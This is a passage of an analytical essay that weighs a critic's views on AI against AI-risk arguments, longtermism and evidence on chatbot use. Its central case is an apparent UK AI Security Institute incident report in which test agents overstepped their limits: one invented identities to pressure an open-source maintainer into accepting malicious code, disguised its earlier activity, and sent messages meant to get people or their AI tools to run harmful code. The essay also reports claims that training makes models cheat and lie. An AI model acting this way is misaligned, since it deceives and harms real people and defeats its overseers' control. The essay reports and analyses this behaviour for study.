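An amateur with six hundred confident answers and no way to check them would be stuck. A proof checker would help with mathematics, but the amateur would still need to know whether it had checked the intended statement and whether anyone had proved it before. A speculative theory in quantum physics often has no comparable check other than an experiment or a patient expert. So Collier's objection to people who skip the calculus still holds despite the recent progress, and better chatbots may even make it more relevant, since their mistakes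 will be harder to spot.

### Two years of ChatGPT

Collier believes that using AI wears away the expertise people need to check its work. Her 2026 video "this is what 2 years of chatgpt does to your brain" is about a career column that *Nature* published on 22 January. Its author, Marcel Bucher, a plant scientist at the University of Cologne, had used ChatGPT every day for work such as grant applications and teaching materials. When he switched off the setting that let OpenAI use his data, two years of chats and project folders disappeared. Collier calls the column "the perfect encapsulation" of how daily use of chatbots "destroys your brain".

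The column doesn't support that. Bucher lost files because he trusted a company to keep the only copy, a mistake people made with laptops long before chatbots. It may be fair to call him careless, or too dependent on one product, but the lost files can't show what happened to his ability to think.

The best-known research on the question is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 54 people aged 18 to 39 from the Boston area to write several essays like those on the SAT, an American college admissions exam. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google's search engine, and the third had no help. Everyone wore an EEG cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Chow reported in *TIME* that the ChatGPT group had the weakest brain activity and also did worse on the study's measures of language and behaviour.

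Naturally, people's brains are less active when a program does much of the writing. Someone using a calculator also does less arithmetic, but that alone doesn't show that they have forgotten how. To find a lasting effect, researchers have to take the tool away. The MIT team had ChatGPT users write without it in a fourth session, but only 18 of the 54 participants returned, and some of those were switching from writing unaided to using ChatGPT. The study can suggest a lasting effect, but it had too few people and only one kind of task to establish one.

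The researchers objected to descriptions like Collier's. Willison (2025) quotes their FAQ, in which they ask people not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage". The request had limited success. Headlines collected on the MIT Media Lab project page include one calling ChatGPT "dangerous for your brain". In Pirate Wires' *ChatGPT Doesn’t Cause Brain Damage* (2025), a psychologist who dislikes what careless chatbot use does to writing still criticises reporters for claiming that an unreviewed draft had proved brain damage.

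Later evidence is still limited. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* notes that brain studies often take three years or more from conception to publication, so research on particular chatbots is out of date when it appears. Some of the best clues come from studies of older technology, such as a 2011 finding that people who expect to have internet access tend to remember how to look up information but not the information itself. Early work on language models suggests that they help experts and hinder beginners, which is a more limited and more plausible worry than Collier's.

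Physicists raise the same worry about their own students. A professor could already hand many student projects to an AI, but von Hippel points out that the main purpose of these projects is to train the student. Using AI well takes much the same skills as programming a calculation, such as being exact about what you mean and noticing when a detail matters. But he thinks using AI is a much worse way to learn them, because a programmer can predict what a change will do and someone writing prompts can't. Anthropic (2026) summarises an essay with a similar argument, which proposes that scientists become "architects of verification" who direct and check the work of machines. Schwartz could direct and check an AI because he had spent decades doing such calculations himself, and nobody has yet shown how a student who skips them would learn to catch a wrong formula.

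## AI doom and longtermism, and the replies of AI-risk proponents

Collier has no known video about AI doom, longtermism or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI risk. She may have mentioned these topics in passing in her videos, but there seems to be no written record of it. No prominent AI-risk proponent seems to have replied to her. Her known arguments are relevant to these topics, though she might not apply them in the ways described here.

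The closest thing to such an exchange involves another physicist on YouTube, Sabine Hossenfelder, who made a video criticizing longtermism. *A critique of longtermism by popular YouTube science channel*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Hossenfelder had misunderstood key ideas and might put thousands of viewers off effective altruism. The poster still wanted people to read the video's comments to find out what longtermists might be getting wrong. One commenter on the post more angrily called most of the video a "political hit job" that misrepresented old papers and dwelt on links to Silicon Valley billionaires. The commenter has a point about the billionaires, since their support for an idea doesn't make it false. Using Collier's criticism of rich men against longtermism would have the same problem.

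At least some people in the AI-risk community agree with Collier about chatbots and amateur physics. A post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument for AI doom developed, is titled *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. It advises readers to design an experiment that could prove their idea wrong, and warns that an idea that survives is still quite likely to be mistaken.

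### Whether a program has to understand to be dangerous

In her 2023 essay, Collier argues that the programs companies sell as AI don't understand anything. AI-risk proponents answer that a system can threaten humanity without understanding anything, because the danger depends on what it can do and what it is aiming at. A chess program, for example, beats every human player whether or not it understands chess.

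The best-known version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares also discussed it on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), which covered "alien drives" and the idea that engineers grow an AI more than they craft it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they keep whatever tendencies produced the scores. Those tendencies may match what the engineers wanted during training but differ from it in other situations. Similarly, evolution favoured human ancestors who had many surviving children, but it produced a liking for sugar and sex, and their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

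AI-risk proponents also argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch you off. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, made this case in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), saying that a capable enough system would disempower anything in its way, whatever its goal and even if it hated no one.

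Collier's example of the cat program supports the first half of this argument. The program's makers wanted it to learn "cat", but it learned something closer to "shiny and transparent", which is the kind of gap between intention and result that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The example doesn't support the second half, because a program that labels pictures doesn't make plans or need money.

Some people in the AI industry think the argument for AI doom is too vague to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They work at Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them it will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, if a badly behaved AI is a warning and a well-behaved one is only hiding its aims, no observation could count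 against doom. A commenter on the forum copy of their essay objected to the demand for empirical evidence alone. The objection is partly fair, since nobody can test extinction by experiment, but researchers can test some of the steps in the argument.

### An attack during a test

The most useful test so far happened by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well new models can carry out cyberattacks by having them attack simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in July in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts. AISI had given them access to the real internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

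In ten of the attempts, a model targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came in a single attempt, so Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 attempts, or about one in five. The attempts weren't independent, however, so that rate is a poor guide to how often it would happen again. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

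In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

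AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped everything within an hour. It then reviewed its older tests, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI accepts some of the blame. In some attempts it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. It had also never told the models to leave real people alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

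In August, AISI couldn't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and called the evidence so far mixed. In a post of 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI returned to the question of why Mythos 5 attacked. An agent that thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise would be less alarming than one that knew the maintainer was real, but the code would have been just as harmful either way.

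The incident is a problem for the view that AI does damage mainly because it doesn't know what it is doing. The program that called a beaker a cat lacked information, but the agent behind the attack researched the maintainers, invented people to put pressure on one of them, and tidied up its earlier activity when someone objected. Whether that amounts to understanding is a philosophical question, and the answer would not have changed the maintainer's problem.

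Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, attributes this sort of behaviour to how models are trained. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, which 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises, he argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. The argument doesn't depend on the word "want", because training strengthens deception if deception raises the score and nobody catches it.

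The incident documents deception in pursuit of a goal, which was mostly undocumented when Collier made her essay, but it is little evidence of how likely AI is to take over or cause extinction. The agent was trying to finish a task that people had given it, and there is no sign that it had any aim beyond that. It didn't try to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems, and a careful volunteer was enough to stop it. To take permanent control from humanity, an AI would have to hold on to a harmful aim for much longer and beat people who were actively trying to stop it.

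### Present harms and the far future

The harms in Collier's essay, such as losing a job or being unable to open a bank account, happen to people who are alive now. In *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author Nathan Sanders argue for putting such harms first. They call the focus on extinction a "misguided bet with our future" and want regulators to deal with biased policing, low pay for data workers and the power of large companies. They also borrow the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

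Longtermists answer by calculating how many lives each choice would save on average. Suppose a government can either save 10,000 lives for certain or spend the same money to reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average, so the first is better. But suppose that a trillion more people will live if humanity survives. One millionth of a trillion is a million, so the second option now saves about 1,008,000 lives on average, about a hundred times as many as the first.

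A reader may doubt that people who don't exist yet should count equally. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in the longtermist newsletter Future Matters, reply that even a low value for each possible life is often enough. If each future person counts for one hundredth of a living one, the second option is still worth 18,000 lives.

No one has measured the "one in a million" probability, and no one could. If it were one in a trillion, a longtermist could get the same million lives by assuming a bigger future, with a million trillion people in it. An argument that can offset any cut in the probability by raising the stakes can be used to justify almost anything. An action meant to reduce the risk might also increase it. For example, someone who founds a careful AI company might speed up the race, and then the huge number of future lives counts against founding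 it. I see no good way around this without evidence that a particular action helps.

Many AI-risk proponents don't rely on tiny probabilities or on future people. A reader called Medo, commenting on Schneier and Sanders' essay, argued that progress had been so fast that AI risk now looked urgent and was no longer a longtermist project. If the chance that AI kills everyone alive within a decade or two is 10 percent, cutting it to 9.9 percent saves 8 million people on average, without counting future people. Medo also pointed out that people already make sacrifices today to limit climate change. The near-term argument is much better than the one about the far future, but it depends entirely on the 10 percent figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

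Schneier and Sanders also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects people to see existential dangers coming early enough to change course. AISI's experience is a small counterexample. It admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for older models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

It is also doubtful that worrying about extinction takes much attention away from present harms. By March 2026 the public had largely stopped talking about the end of the world, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If that talk had been crowding out present harms, efforts to address them should have benefited when it faded. But in the United States, the rules against biased lending got weaker that April. A change of government explains that better than anything AI-risk proponents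 did, so borrowers had more powerful opponents than people worried about extinction.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a middle position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factory owners had to reorganise their work around it. They expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects in the same way, and argue that policy should aim at resilience, so that society can withstand harms nobody predicted.

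The maintainer who rejected the malicious code is a good example of resilience, and the same habit of checking would help with Collier's everyday errors. Their position is weakest when applied to AI companies themselves. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use a model in its own research the day it finishes training. AISI warns about this kind of setting, where capable agents have privileged access before the public sees them.

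### Whether doom is advertising

A company that warns its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Collier's complaint about overselling naturally applies to such warnings too, whether or not she would apply it to them. Schneier and Sanders add a second commercial motive, arguing that the regulations Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for in 2023 would protect large companies from start-ups because compliance would be expensive.

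The astrophysicist Adam Becker makes a related attack on the billionaires' visions of the future. In Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), he argues that the billionaires have little or no expertise in engineering or astrophysics and little to support their claims except money. This argument is stronger against plans for space colonies than against AI doom, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people to warn of doom, did much of the research that made modern AI possible. Collier's video on Lord Kelvin suggests a better reply to them. Kelvin was outside his field when he spoke about aviation, and Hinton and Bengio may be outside theirs when they forecast the fate of humanity. But that isn't anyone's field, so the same objection applies to people who are sure nothing will happen.

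Many people who warn about AI don't sell it. Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who helps set the Doomsday Clock, called AI a major threat to humanity on Liron Shapira's podcast in February 2026. Michael Nielsen, who has written a series of essays on the risk, told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he sympathises with people who are excited about AI, but that it has a possible "enormous negative downside". He said he used to roll his eyes when the Pope or the United Nations commented on the subject. Authors and podcasters do have books and episodes to promote, but a book that demands a halt to AI development is unlikely to be an advertisement for AI.

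Even a company that profits from talk of doom may be correct, just as a locksmith can be right about burglars. Checking its claims requires evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company. In the case of Mythos 5, a government institute found the behaviour, and GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its rules.
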